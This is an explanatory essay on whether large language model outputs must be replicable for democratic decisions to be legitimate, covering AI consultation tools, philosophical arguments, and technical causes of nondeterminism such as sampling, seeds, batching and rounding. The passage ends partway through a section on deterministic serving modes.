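# Must the outputs of large language models be replicable for democratic decisions to be legitimate?

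## What is the argument that LLM outputs threaten democratic legitimacy?

Large language models (LLMs) are neural networks that learn from text and produce text. Public bodies have begun to use them to sort and summarise what citizens write. Some researchers want to use them for more, such as drafting compromises or predicting how people would vote on proposals they have never seen. One objection to these uses is that a democratic decision is legitimate only if the process behind it is transparent, that a process is transparent only if others can replicate it, and that nobody can replicate what an LLM does.

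Suppose a city asks its residents whether to close the main shopping street to cars, and 20,000 of them reply in their own words. The planning office cannot read all the replies closely, so an official has an LLM produce a two-page summary. It says that most residents support the closure as long as deliveries can continue, while a minority fears for trade. The council closes the street. A shopkeeper who wrote against the closure then asks how the LLM concluded from the replies that most residents support it. The official can hand over the replies, the prompt and the name of the model, but neither the official nor the shopkeeper can follow the calculation that produced the summary. If the office had held a vote, there would be a tally that the shopkeeper could check by recounting the votes.

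Real consultations come close to this. In England, MHCLG's *Using AI to support faster local plan consultation analysis* (2026), a blog post from the housing ministry, describes PlanAI, a tool that Greater Cambridge's planning service developed with the University of Liverpool. In a first trial it cut the time needed to analyse responses from about 18.5 hours to about 16 minutes, and five more planning authorities then tried it. In Greenwich, where 600 respondents sent 3,000 comments, staff found that the tool had attached some comments to the wrong policies. Some of the pilot's thematic reports did not at first show how many responses each issue had drawn, which is what the shopkeeper wants to know. Greater Cambridge let people refuse AI summarising. About 5% did so in its latest consultation, and officers analysed their replies by hand. The ministry treats the output as a first draft for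 officers to check, and the tool makes no recommendations.

AI tools can also inform decisions with higher stakes than a local plan. Horton (2025), in *Government-built AI ‘Consult’ Saves Thousands of Staff Days*, reported that a British government tool called Consult analysed more than 50,000 responses to a review of the water industry, and that the review informed the decision to abolish Ofwat, the industry's regulator. Departments can join a waiting list for the tool ahead of a full rollout planned for 2027, according to the government's page, *Consult* (2026). In the United States, Gizmodo's *A Kentucky Town Experimented With AI. The Results Were Stunning* describes a month-long "town hall" in Bowling Green that drew nearly 8,000 residents with the help of AI. In the British cases, officials or ministers still make the decision, but the objection applies to the extent that they rely on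 the software's interpretation of the replies.

### From the replies to the summary

An LLM works on tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes the probability of each possible next token, p(xₜ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₜ; θ), then picks one, adds it to the sequence and repeats the process. Here x₁, …, xₜ are the tokens so far, and θ is the model's parameters, also known as weights. These are numbers, set during training, that determine what the model computes. The largest models have trillions of them. Engineers don't choose them one by one, and no single parameter corresponds to a rule such as "count each resident once".

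A large language model performs about two arithmetic operations for every parameter in use to produce one token. If it uses 100 billion parameters for each token, a 500-word summary, or some 650 tokens, takes roughly 130 trillion operations, not counting those needed to read the replies. A person doing one operation a second would need about four million years to complete them.

Many of the proposals for AI in democracy concern deliberation platforms, software through which many people propose ideas, react to them and see a summary of where the group stands. The computer scientist Davide Grossi (2026), in *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation*, describes this process as a loop. Participants submit ideas as text, and others react to them, for example by approving or disapproving. The platform records the reactions in a table with a row for each participant and a column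 for each idea. Each entry is 1 if the participant approves of the idea, 0 if they disapprove and a star if their view is unknown. With 20,000 residents and 1,000 ideas, the table has 20 million entries, and nearly all of them will be stars because nobody can react to a thousand ideas. The platform then shows participants a summary of the group's views, which Grossi calls sense-making, and they respond with new ideas.

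That picture matters more than an ordinary summary because each participant has seen only a handful of the ideas and has no other view of the whole. Participants then respond to it in the next round of proposals, so if it leaves out a group, that group's concerns may drop out of the discussion. Platforms already in use can build the picture from the table of reactions alone. Polis draws a map that places people with similar reactions near each other, and LiquidFeedback ranks the proposals. LLMs are used when the platform also has to interpret or write text, for instance to extract the reasons people gave or, as in Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, to draft a statement that the whole group might endorse.

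### What the shopkeeper is owed

A decision or institution is legitimate, as the term is used here, if it has a rightful claim to acceptance by the people it binds, including those who lost. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) separates this normative sense from a descriptive one, best known from the sociologist Max Weber, which concerns what people believe about those who hold authority. Surveys and experiments measure the descriptive kind, called perceived legitimacy. It can differ from normative legitimacy, since citizens may trust a rigged count or reject an honest one.

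John Rawls also held that legitimacy is a weaker demand than justice, so institutions can be legitimate and still unjust. The shopkeeper can therefore believe that closing the street was a mistake, even an unfair one, and still have reason to go along with it. On many accounts, that reason comes from the procedure used to make the decision. Philosophers disagree about whether the quality of the result matters too, but the objection to LLMs is about procedure, so it would stand even if the summary were perfectly accurate.

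Political scientists use the term "losers' consent" when people who did not get the outcome they wanted still accept it as legitimate. In *AI and Collective Decisions*, Fulay, Ravi and colleagues (2026) use this term and test a system that let participants hear the experiences behind other people's views. All 181 participants in their randomised experiment faced decisions that went against their stated preferences, and those who explored a visual display of others' views rated the decisions as more legitimate. The experiment measured perceived legitimacy, whereas Grossi and others who share his worry are concerned with whether decisions deserve to be accepted.

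How much is owed also depends on the stakes. A high-stakes decision uses public power in ways that seriously affect people's rights, income, liberty or laws. Closing a street may well be high-stakes for someone whose living depends on passing cars, but choosing the colour of the new benches is not.

### Grossi's argument

Most of Grossi's paper is about the mathematics of deliberation platforms, and he has no quarrel with artificial intelligence as such. He points out that several of the methods he discusses, among them the one that draws the Polis map, are long-established AI algorithms. His caution concerns deep learning, the family of techniques to which LLMs belong, and he sets out the reason in one short passage. Spelled out, it contains five claims:

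1. Democratic decisions must be transparent.
2. A decision is transparent when people can easily replicate the process that led to it. Where software produced the outcome, that process is a computation.
3. Nobody can feasibly replicate the computation behind a given LLM output, because trillions of hidden parameters enter into it.
4. If nobody can replicate a computation in practice, nobody can justify it to a user, even in principle.
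5. A democratic process that rests on computations nobody can justify to its users may lose legitimacy, at least where the stakes are high.

A city that bases an important decision on an LLM's output therefore puts the legitimacy of that decision at risk. Grossi writes of a "tension" with democratic demands and a "potential to undermine" legitimacy, and he recommends caution rather than a ban. He expects LLMs to be very useful for some purposes, such as translating between participants who speak different languages, but he thinks a trade-off with legitimacy will always remain.

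Grossi adds in a footnote that LLM outputs cannot be replicated even by someone who has the random seeds, the starting numbers that fix the sequence of a program's random choices. His objection is therefore not simply that LLMs involve chance. He also makes an exception for decisions where legitimacy is not a pressing concern, such as those that come up very often and matter little each time. A platform's choice of which comment to show next, made thousands of times a day, might qualify. For other decisions, he would lean towards a simpler algorithm that does the job approximately, even where an LLM would do it better.

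Only the claim about the LLM's computation is technical. Engineers can check whether a second run on the same input gives the same output, how much that run costs, and who is able to do it. Grossi also offers an explanation, the number of parameters, which can be tested separately, since replication might fail for some other reason or succeed despite the model's size. The claim depends heavily on what "hidden" and "easily" mean. "Hidden" may mean that a company keeps the parameters secret, or that the parameters are available but nobody can interpret them. Whether replication can be done "easily" depends on who is doing it, because a task can be easy for a university with a computing cluster but hopeless for a shopkeeper.

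The other four claims are moral or philosophical, and no measurement could settle them. One is that democracy requires transparency, which is a claim about what citizens owe one another. Another defines transparency as easy replication, but writers in other fields define the words differently. In a chapter on the use of LLMs in social science, Timoneda and Vallejo Vera (2026), in *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research*, call a result replicable when the same data, code and model yield it again, and an analysis transparent when an outside observer can understand and verify all its parts. Under these definitions, a process could have either property without the other. A sealed box that always returns the same answer to the same question is replicable but opaque. A committee that publishes all its documents and the full minutes of its debate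 may be transparent, even though nobody could rerun the debate and count on the same vote. Grossi joins the two ideas, which is how the argument gets from a technical fact about replication to a democratic failing.

The claim about justification gives Grossi a second way to reach his conclusion. Readers who reject his definition of a transparent process as one people can rerun could still agree that officials must be able to justify a computation to the people it affects, and that they cannot do so when nobody can repeat it. Readers could also accept the argument from transparency while denying that justification requires replication. Both arguments depend on the technical claim, and would fail if ordinary citizens, or people they trust, could easily replicate an LLM's computation.

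As part of the same claim, Grossi writes that a computation which cannot be replicated in practice "cannot in principle be justified to a user". What is impossible in principle is impossible in practice, but the reverse does not usually follow, because much that is impossible today for want of money, equipment or access becomes possible later. On one reading, justification is itself a practical matter, so an official who can offer the shopkeeper only a check that exists in theory has not justified anything to her, because she cannot use it. On another reading, no explanation, audit or future tool could ever stand in for the missing replication. The second reading is much stronger, and Grossi's short passage does not make clear which is meant.

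The team that built the Habermas Machine, one such system, shares part of the worry. In a later paper, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) observe that language models can handle very varied input because they do not follow prescribed, deterministic rules. They grant that the resulting "opacity and unpredictability" can undermine the legitimacy of the output. They differ from Grossi on the remedy, and want to build principles of fairness into the design and monitor the system continuously.

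### Lazar and Manuali: reasons to accept defeat

The philosophers Lazar and Manuali had already reached a similar conclusion by a different argument. In *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy* (2024, revised 2025), they ask whether LLMs advance the values that make democracy worth having when they do three tasks researchers have proposed for them: summarising what people say, aggregating opinions over the summaries, and standing in for voters by predicting their preferences.

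Lazar and Manuali call one of those values conciliation. People in a democracy want incompatible things and disagree deeply about what is right, and some have far more power and money than others, yet they have to settle on common rules and go on living together. A procedure conciliates when it settles the conflict in a way that the people who come off worse have reason to accept. Lazar and Manuali consider fair and transparent decision procedures a practical necessity because the outcome will not win over the side that lost.

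Voting shows what such a procedure can offer. A voting rule is a mathematical function that takes the ballots as input and returns a result, and anyone can apply it again. Suppose the city had put three options to a vote, and closing the street to cars got 8,400 votes, leaving it open got 7,100, and allowing only buses got 4,500. If the option with the most votes wins, the street closes. The shopkeeper can recount the ballots and see that her side lost by 1,300 votes. She can also try another rule, which drops the least popular option, buses, and counts its supporters' second choices instead. If 1,500 of them preferred closing the street and 3,000 preferred leaving it open, her side would have won by 10,100 to 9,900. That gives her a specific complaint about the rule, which she can raise before the next vote. She also has a reason to accept this result, because the rule was public beforehand,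 treated her ballot like everyone else's, and could just as well have gone against her opponents.

An LLM's verdict that "most residents support the closure" offers her none of this. No stated rule determines how much her letter counted beside a longer or better-written one, so she cannot work out how many more letters like hers would have turned "most" into "about half", and she has no rule to campaign against. An LLM with all its settings fixed is also, in a sense, a function from inputs to outputs, but she cannot inspect it as she can inspect the rule that the option with the most votes wins, so it does not help her see why she should accept having lost.

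Grossi's argument and Lazar and Manuali's are both about procedure. Both compare LLMs with methods that people can check, and both treat opacity as a democratic problem. But Grossi starts from justification to users. The resident who wanted the street closed is a user too, so on his view she has as much claim to a justification as the shopkeeper has. Lazar and Manuali start from the losers' reasons to accept a decision, so their argument focuses on the shopkeeper. For them, being able to inspect and rerun the procedure matters because it can give her a reason to accept the decision.

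The two objections therefore need different answers. If the city could give every resident an easy way to repeat the LLM's computation and get the same two pages, Grossi's technical claim would be false and his objection would fail. The shopkeeper might still ask why the verdict should bind her. Grossi's argument also weakens as the stakes fall, whereas the argument from conciliation weakens when there is little conflict to settle, such as when nearly everyone wants the same thing, however important it is.

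A third version of the worry does not involve replication. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) also calls opacity a defect of legitimacy, because people can recognise power as rightful only if they receive reasons they can understand and evaluate. The paper would accept "credible substitutes" where the reasons themselves are unavailable. Neither a strict reading of Grossi nor the comparison with voting rules obviously allows such substitutes.

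The practical advice also differs. Grossi would have designers weigh legitimacy against performance for each function of a platform. Lazar and Manuali, whose paper has since appeared in *Minds and Machines*, would instead keep LLMs well away from formal democratic decision-making. They see a better use for them in the informal public sphere, where people look for information, form groups and hold their leaders to account. On their view, the shopkeeper may use an LLM to understand the traffic plan and rally her neighbours against it, but the council should not let one decide what the city's residents want.

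## Why does the same prompt give different answers, and does a fixed random seed stop it?

Suppose the shopkeeper obtains the 20,000 replies and the official's prompt, sends them to the same model, and gets back a summary in which residents are "divided" over the closure. This can happen even if neither she nor the official did anything wrong, because LLMs normally choose their words partly by chance. An obvious suggestion is to fix the random seed so that the same random choices can be repeated. Grossi says in a footnote that this would not make an output replicable. He is right about hosted models, which run on their owners' servers, but the number of parameters is not the main reason.

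### Drawing a token

After writing "Most residents", a model might have only two possible next tokens, "support" with a probability of 0.7 and "oppose" with a probability of 0.3. The program assigns the numbers from 0 up to 0.7 to "support" and the rest, up to 1, to "oppose". It then generates a random number between 0 and 1. If the number is 0.412, the next word is "support"; if it is 0.905, the next word is "oppose". Over many runs, about seven in ten summaries will have "support" at this point. A real model has tens of thousands of tokens to choose from, and the program draws a new random number for each token it adds.

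A random number generator uses a formula to turn the seed into a long sequence of numbers with no obvious pattern. In the programming language Python, for example, the standard generator always begins with 0.639, 0.025 and 0.275 when the seed is 42, and with 0.844, 0.758 and 0.421 when the seed is 0. Seed 42 therefore gives "support" and seed 0 gives "oppose" every time someone repeats the draw.

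Temperature adjusts the probabilities before the draw. At temperature T, the program raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. A temperature of 1 changes nothing. At 0.5, the program squares 0.7 and 0.3 to get 0.49 and 0.09, and the probability of "support" rises to 0.49/0.58, or 84%. At 2, it falls to about 60%. *Entropy in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the same effect, in which a low temperature favours the tokens that were already most likely and a high one gives the others a better chance. At zero, the formula would require dividing by zero, so programs take the most likely token every time instead. There is then no draw, so the seed has no effect.

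Two other settings, top-k and top-p, remove unlikely tokens before the draw. Top-k keeps the k most likely tokens, while top-p keeps the smallest group of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. With a top-p of 0.6, "support" would be the only token left.

The standard advice for researchers who want repeatable results is to set the temperature to zero and fix a seed. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026), written for social scientists and humanities scholars, gives this advice and labels a temperature of zero "deterministic".

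### Settings that users can no longer choose

A council often could not follow this recipe with a current hosted model. OpenAI's developer guide, *Using GPT-6.2*, lists temperature and top-p as unsupported and tells developers to omit both. Google deprecated temperature, top-p and top-k in July 2026, starting with Gemini 3.6 Flash. Its servers ignore the settings for that model, and Google has announced that later generations will return an error if a request includes them. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 also returns an error for any temperature other than the default, according to the documentation of LiteLLM, a tool that passes requests to many companies' models.

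Google advises developers who want more determinism to write explicit rules for their task into the model's instructions. This may help, because a precise instruction can push the probability of one answer close to 1. But a summary contains hundreds of tokens, so even if the most likely token has a probability of 0.99 at each step, two runs will probably differ somewhere.

OpenAI introduced a seed setting in November 2023 but promised only a "best effort" to return the same result for the same request. Its documentation warned of a small chance that responses would differ even when everything the user could see was unchanged. Users on the company's forum have since noticed that OpenAI marks the setting as deprecated. One of them argued in *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?* that it had never been much use because the models computed different token probabilities on every run.

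Users also may not know which settings apply when they choose none. *Ask a Language Model for Lottery Numbers* (2026) asked models from six companies for lottery numbers, 200 times each. It lists the temperature and other sampling settings as "unknown" because none of the six services disclosed its defaults.

### Rounding, and other people's requests

The same prompt can give different texts even at a temperature of zero, where the choice of tokens involves no chance. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) tested two older models by repeating exactly the same prompts at this setting. GPT-4o mini produced distinct outputs in about 24% of runs and Llama 3.1 8B in about 9%. At a temperature of 0.7, almost every run produced a new text.

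The differences begin with rounding. Computers store most numbers to a limited number of digits, so the result of a long sum can depend on the order of the additions. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits, and a model's score for "support" is the sum of 1,000 and four 4s, while its score for "oppose" is 1,010. The correct total for "support" is 1,016, which is higher. But if the computer starts with 1,000 and adds the 4s one at a time, it gets 1,004 each time and rounds it back to 1,000, so "oppose" wins. If it adds the four 4s together first, it gets 16, and 1,000 + 16 rounds to 1,020, so "support" wins.

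Many LLMs store numbers in a format with only two or three significant decimal digits, although they usually keep more while adding. A model adds thousands of products to get a single score and repeats this in layer after layer, so small discrepancies can start in many places. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, which Horace He and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines published in September 2025, gives an example with eight numbers whose exact sum is zero. A program added them in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different answers, all of them tiny.

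He thinks the chips are mostly not the reason the order changes from one run to the next, although engineers often blame them. Graphics processors do many additions at the same time, and if the program added each partial result as soon as it was ready, the order would depend on which part of the chip finished first. But the operations a model needs to produce text do not generally add numbers in order of arrival. When he repeated the same large matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a graphics processor, the results were bitwise identical, meaning equal in every digit the computer stores.

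He traces the variation to the number of requests the server is handling. Servers process several users' requests together in a batch to use the hardware more efficiently. When the batch is large, each of the chip's cores can compute one long sum from beginning to end. When the batch is small, this would leave some cores idle, so the program may split a sum of 100 numbers into five groups of 20, give each group to a different core and then add the five subtotals. This changes the order of the additions, which can change the last digit of the result.

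The server is deterministic in the sense that if every user sent exactly the same requests at exactly the same moments again, everyone would get the same answers. But the shopkeeper cannot arrange that. If the official ran the prompt at noon on a busy weekday and she repeats it late at night, her request will probably be processed in a smaller batch, and she cannot find out how large either batch was. Other users' requests are effectively random to her, and no seed that she or the official could set affects them.

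### A thousand runs of one prompt

To measure the effect, Thinking Machines gave the open-weight model Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and let it write 1,000 tokens each time. They got 80 different texts, and the most common one appeared 78 times.

All 1,000 texts were identical for the first 102 tokens, which ended with "Feynman was born on May 11, 1918, in". Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". The two continuations must have had almost equal scores, so a difference in a late decimal place could change which one scored higher. Once two texts differ by a word, the model computes every later token from a different sequence, so the texts can diverge further. The 992 texts had split many more times by the end.

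The researchers then replaced the operations that were sensitive to batch size with versions that add numbers in the same order regardless of the load on the server. They ran the prompt another 1,000 times, and all the outputs were identical. The change makes the model slower but needs no new hardware.

How serious the original variation was depends on what the reader wants from the text. Only 7.8% of the runs gave the most common full text, but all 1,000 texts were correct at the point where they first differed, because Queens is part of New York City. A planning officer might not care about that difference, but she would care if the texts split between "support" and "oppose". Rounding can cause either kind of split wherever two tokens have nearly equal scores.

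Other experiments suggest that the variation can affect the conclusion as well as the wording. Akimitsu (2026), in *Wrong and More Confident*, gave 38 models 60 graduate-level economics problems, each in four versions, and ran each version five times with the temperature set to zero. Akimitsu scored the consistency of the final answers, giving 1 if all five were the same and subtracting 0.2 for each change of answer. The averages for the four versions were between 0.86 and 0.88, so the final answer changed about 0.6 or 0.7 times on average over five runs. Rounding may not account for all of these changes, since some of the services may have ignored the temperature setting.

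*Introducing Background Temperature to Characterise Hidden Randomness in Large Language Models* proposes a measure of this leftover variation called background temperature, which is a system's effective temperature when its nominal temperature is zero. It depends on the whole installation, including the server and its software, so the same model can have a different background temperature on another company's machines.

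The Qwen experiment also counts against Grossi's view that replication fails because of the number of parameters. Qwen3-235B produced 80 different texts before the researchers changed the order of the additions and only one afterwards, with the same 235 billion parameters each time. Size affects how much a second run costs and who can afford it, but it did not cause the differences between these runs. The results for Llama 3.1 8B, which has 8 billion parameters, suggest that a far smaller model would also give different answers if its server handled requests in the usual way.

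### A different model under the same name

In *Randomness In Large Language Models*, a paper for economists who use LLMs to produce data, Coqueret, Llull and colleagues (2026) list four reasons why identical requests can get different answers. Two are rounding and deliberate sampling. A third is expert routing. Many large models send each token through only a few of their many sub-networks, called experts, and the route may differ between runs. The fourth is the silent update, when a company changes a hosted model without telling its users. Setting the temperature to zero, where the service allows it, addresses only the sampling. Coqueret and colleagues conclude that exact reproduction is generally impossible with a company's hosted model.

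Companies also replace models openly, sometimes within two months of release. Google released Gemini 3.7 Flash on 13 August 2026. According to its changelog, Google deprecated the model on 8 October and began sending all requests for it to Gemini 3.8 Flash. Gemini 3.7 Flash was one of the six models in the lottery-number experiment on 1 September. Anyone who reran the same code with the same model name after the switch, less than six weeks later, would have been testing a different model. So would a council that had used the model for a consultation in September and ran it again after the switch to answer objections.

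Sometimes an old model remains available only to some people. In September 2026, Google restricted its Gemini 2.5 models to customers who had actively used them before. A city that had been using one could still repeat its summary, but a resident with a new account could not. Google had shut down the Gemini 2.0 Flash models altogether in June.

OpenAI introduced a "system fingerprint" along with the seed to help users detect such changes. The fingerprint is a code that identifies the combination of weights, infrastructure and settings behind a response. Users could compare the codes from two runs to see whether something had changed in between, which OpenAI expected to happen a few times a year. If the code had changed, users knew why the seed had stopped working, but they could not go back to the earlier configuration.

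Open-weight models avoid the problem of updates because anyone can keep a copy of the parameters. But another type of graphics processor, or another version of the same software library, may add numbers in a different order. Thinking Machines note that the results may then differ, even though each machine gives the same result every time. For that reason, Coqueret and colleagues say that the reproducibility of a locally run model depends on the complete set of hardware and software, not just on the model.

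### What a fixed seed proves

A fixed seed makes the random draws repeatable, but it doesn't prevent differences caused by rounding, updates or hardware, and these can change which token a draw selects. Suppose that rounding moves the boundary between "support" and "oppose" from 0.7 in the first run to 0.699 in the second. If the seed produces the number 0.6995, the first run gives "support" and the second gives "oppose". The chance of any one number falling in that gap is one in a thousand. But a 500-word summary takes about 650 draws, and if the gap were that wide each time, the chance of at least one changed token would be 1 − 0.999⁶⁵⁰, or about 48%. Microsoft, which offers a seed setting as a preview feature, warns that longer outputs are generally less deterministic even with a seed.

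If engineers can remove all this, as Thinking Machines did on their own server, the official could publish the replies, the prompt, the model and the fixed seed, and anyone able to run the model would get the same two pages. That would show that the official had not made up the summary or quietly edited it afterwards.

Reproducing the summary with a fixed seed would not show that it was right. Suppose 70% of seeds lead to "most residents support the closure" and 30% to "most residents oppose the closure". If the city publishes seed 42, which gives the first answer, anyone can reproduce that answer. The shopkeeper could confirm that her city got it, but not that it was typical, let alone accurate. In Akimitsu's experiment, the models were much more consistent than correct, giving the right final answer only 52.5% of the time. When Akimitsu added an irrelevant passage to a problem, models without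 a reasoning mode tended to repeat the same wrong answer across runs.

Social scientists who use LLMs have been moving away from requiring identical output. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera instead want researchers to run a task several times, report how much the results vary, and count a replication as successful if it falls within margins fixed in advance, such as two standard deviations either side of the original average. The city could do something similar. If the output was "majority support" in 70 of 100 runs, the standard deviation of that figure would be about 4.6 percentage points, and a second set of 100 runs would count as a successful replication if 61 to 79 of them gave the same output. By reporting the 70 out of 100, the city would also show the shopkeeper how uncertain the model's verdict was, which a single summary with a seed attached would hide.

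### Trying seeds until one fits

A seed also creates an opportunity for abuse in decisions about individuals. Suppose an agency uses an LLM to read benefit applications and answer "approve" or "reject", and 30% of runs for one applicant end in rejection. An official who dislikes her can try one seed after another, keep the first run that ends in rejection and delete the rest. The chance that five seeds all lead to approval is 0.7⁵, or about 17%, so the official has about an 83% chance of getting a rejection within five attempts, and a 97% chance within ten. An official who wanted to help a friend in the same position would have a 91% chance of getting an approval within two attempts.

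This is a problem for the argument about replication, because the rejection would pass the test. The file would contain the application, the prompt, the model and the seed, and anyone who repeated the computation would get "reject", so the dishonest decision would be as replicable as an honest one. An auditor could discover the trick by running the application with fresh seeds or by looking at many cases together. Among 100 applicants like her, an honest official would reject about 30, and one who tried five seeds for each would reject about 83. But nobody could tell from a single file whether the applicant had been cheated or had been unlucky.

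If the official had to use one seed for everybody and the answer was a single word, every applicant would face the same random number, and whoever picked the seed would in effect set the pass mark. Seed 0 starts with 0.844, so everyone whose probability of approval was below 84.4% would be rejected. Seed 42 starts with 0.639, so many of those same people would be approved.

Officials using a hosted model can resend the same request until they like the answer, even without access to the seed. A complete log of their requests would expose this. Since 26 October 2026, Google has stored the requests of new paying projects by default on one of its main services, but the customer can turn this off.

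### Fixing the seed before anyone knows what it will do

*Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) discussed this problem before LLMs were in common use. One of its examples is the lottery through which the United States awards some of its immigrant visas. A government that runs such a lottery on a computer could repeat it in private until the people it wanted won. The paper proposes that the government commit to a seed beforehand or draw one in public, so that it cannot choose the seed once it can see the consequences.

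A cryptographic commitment works like a sealed envelope. The agency chooses a seed s and a long random number r, and uses a hash function H to compute a short code from them, c = H(s, r). A hash function is easy to compute but practically impossible to run backwards, and nobody knows how to find two different inputs that give the same code. The agency publishes c before the applications arrive. People cannot work out the seed from c, so they cannot tailor their applications to it, and the agency cannot switch to another seed without being caught. After the decisions, the agency publishes s and r. Anyone can then compute H(s, r), check that it matches c, and repeat the decisions using s.

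If the agency already has the applications, it can try a thousand seeds in private and then commit to the one whose results it prefers. Drawing the seed in public prevents this, but only if the draw comes after the list of applicants has closed. The agency can also compute the final seed from its own committed number and a public one drawn later, so that neither the agency nor anyone who tampers with the public draw can steer the result alone.

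The Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops technical standards for the internet, has a written procedure for the public version. It picks the voting members of its nominating committee at random from volunteers, and RFC 3797, which Donald Eastlake wrote in 2004, describes how to do this so that anyone can check the result. The organisers publish a numbered list of the volunteers and announce which public sources of randomness they will use, such as the winning numbers of a government lottery on a particular future date. When the numbers come out, a program joins them into one string, adds a counter and applies a hash function, which yields a very large whole number. The program divides this number by the number of people on the list, and the remainder determines who is chosen. If there are 20 names and the remainder is 6, the seventh person gets the seat. For the next seat, the program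 raises the counter by one and repeats the calculation with the remaining 19 names.

A benefits agency could borrow most of this. It would close the list of applications on a Friday, then create a separate seed for each applicant by hashing Saturday's lottery numbers together with her place on the list. It would also have to publish the prompt and the exact model beforehand, since an official who cannot change the seed can still change the wording. In *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models*, changes to the input raised the share of distinct outputs from 24% to 57% for GPT-4o mini at temperature zero.

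The procedure is weaker when an LLM does the computation. The nominating committee's program gives every volunteer the same result on any laptop. If an LLM's answer also depends on server load, the official can rerun the agreed seed until the answer changes. If only 4% of reruns turned an approval into a rejection, five attempts would produce at least one rejection about 18% of the time, and the official could blame any later mismatch on rounding. Seed commitment therefore needs a model that accepts a seed, as well as the kind of exact repeatability that Thinking Machines achieved.

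Even when a fixed seed works as intended, the applicant's result still depends on chance. That is acceptable in a visa lottery or a draw for committee seats, because everyone in the pool qualifies and the organisers have decided to select among them at random. But a person who applies for a benefit is normally either entitled to it or not, depending on the law and the facts of her case. If she is entitled, a 30% chance of rejection is a 30% chance of error, and drawing the seed in public would not reduce it.

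## Can an LLM's computation be replicated exactly, and who could do it?

Committing to a seed in advance achieves little unless somebody can later rerun the same computation. Grossi thinks nobody can, "because of the sheer number (in the trillions) of hidden parameters". The Qwen experiment showed that the parameters don't cause two runs to differ. They might still make a second run too slow or too expensive, but a simple calculation is enough to check whether they do.

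### A million years by hand

Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2.6* describes an open-weight model with one trillion parameters, about the size Grossi has in mind. The model uses only 32 billion of them for any one token, because nearly all of its layers contain 384 subnetworks, called experts, and each token goes through only eight of these plus one that every token shares. At two operations for each parameter used, one token takes 64 billion operations and a 500-token summary takes 3.2 × 10¹³. A person doing one operation a second would need about a million years to compute the summary.

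*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) estimates that a current server processor can sustain about 16 trillion operations a second. At that speed, the arithmetic for the summary takes two seconds. A real rerun takes longer because the model generates one token at a time and the machine must fetch the weights from memory for each one, but it still takes seconds or minutes on suitable machines.

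Reading the replies takes much more computation than writing the summary. If the 20,000 replies average 100 tokens, they total two million tokens. Kimi K2.6 accepts about 256,000 at once, so the planning office would have to feed them in at least eight pieces. The reading takes about 1.3 × 10¹⁷ operations, or four billion years by hand. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) measured 527 trillion operations a second on a single H100, an Nvidia graphics processor, when it multiplied large matrices. At that rate the reading would take about four minutes. The rule of two operations per parameter leaves out some of the work of relating tokens to one another, which grows with the length of the prompt, so the reading would take longer than this, but not years.

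Checking by hand would be an odd test, because algorithms much simpler than an LLM would fail it too. Just reading the 20 million entries in a deliberation platform's table of reactions, at one per second, would take 231 days. Grossi doesn't object to algorithms that work on such tables, so he must allow people to replicate a computation with a computer. If they can use a computer, an LLM's size no longer rules out a rerun.

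Hatta (2026), in *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft*, starts from the same fact as Grossi but draws nearly the opposite conclusion. Hatta argues that a model's size is a reason to rely on replication, because nobody can audit a trillion-parameter model by reading it and the only audit left is to check that the declared inputs produce the claimed outputs.

Hatta is mostly concerned with how developers build a model, a process that is far harder to replicate. The weights depend on the training data, the sequence of random numbers, the software and the hardware. Someone who has only the weights cannot confirm that they came from the training process the developer describes, and repeating the training of a large model costs far more than most institutions could pay. If the process behind the street closure includes training the model, hardly anyone could replicate it. But Grossi writes of the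 computation that leads to a specific output, which more naturally means the run that produced the summary. Likewise, a recount starts from the ballots, and voters do not have to decide again. The comparison is limited, though, because if the training data had given the model a bias in favour of car-free streets, every rerun would reproduce it.

### What has to match

A second run gives a bitwise identical result only if it rounds every number in the same way. Cankaya investigated what this takes on graphics processors rented from two cloud companies, using standard software without any special settings for repeatability. Leaving aside the random choice of tokens, repeated runs agreed in every digit as long as certain conditions stayed the same. With the sampler added, the city would have to keep or record:

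- the weights, in the number format in which the model ran
- the full prompt, including any instructions that the service adds out of sight
- the version of every piece of software, down to the library that multiplies matrices
- the type of chip
- the way the software divided the model among several chips
- the batch size at each step
- the state of the sampler, meaning its settings, the seed and how far it has got in the sequence of random numbers

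Two A100 processors from different cloud companies gave the same results, so the city would need a chip of the same type, but not the original one. The number of other users' requests could affect the result, but their content never did. Above about 4,000 tokens, batch size stopped making a difference while the model was reading the prompt, though it still could while the model was writing. Moving between versions 12.8 and 12.9 of Nvidia's toolkit changed nothing, but the values inside a model differed by 1 to 5% between versions 11.8 and 12.1.

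One model, Kimi-K2-Thinking (from the same family as Kimi K2.6), gave different results across runs even under fixed conditions. Cankaya traced the problem to the software that unpacks the model's compressed weights. This software adds some numbers in whatever order they arrive. In another test, a much smaller model, Qwen 3 8B, gave identical results with one program for unpacking weights but not with another. The cause is therefore software that an operator can replace.

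Even if a city keeps all these records, the old chips may no longer be in use when a lawsuit reaches court years later. Cankaya wrote a program that runs on an ordinary processor and imitates the rounding of several Nvidia chips. For one of the two main kinds of block in Qwen3-4B, its results exactly matched those of four chip types. For the other, more complicated kind, it exactly reproduced 71 million intermediate values. Imitating a chip this closely probably takes at least ten times as much computing as the plain arithmetic. The program does not yet handle models divided into experts, such as Kimi K2.6, but Cankaya expects that it could, because they use the same basic operations.

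### Deterministic modes that sometimes fail

vLLM and SGLang, two widely used programs for running open-weight models on servers, both have a setting that handles this for the operator. It is called "batch-invariant" in vLLM and "deterministic" in SGLang.

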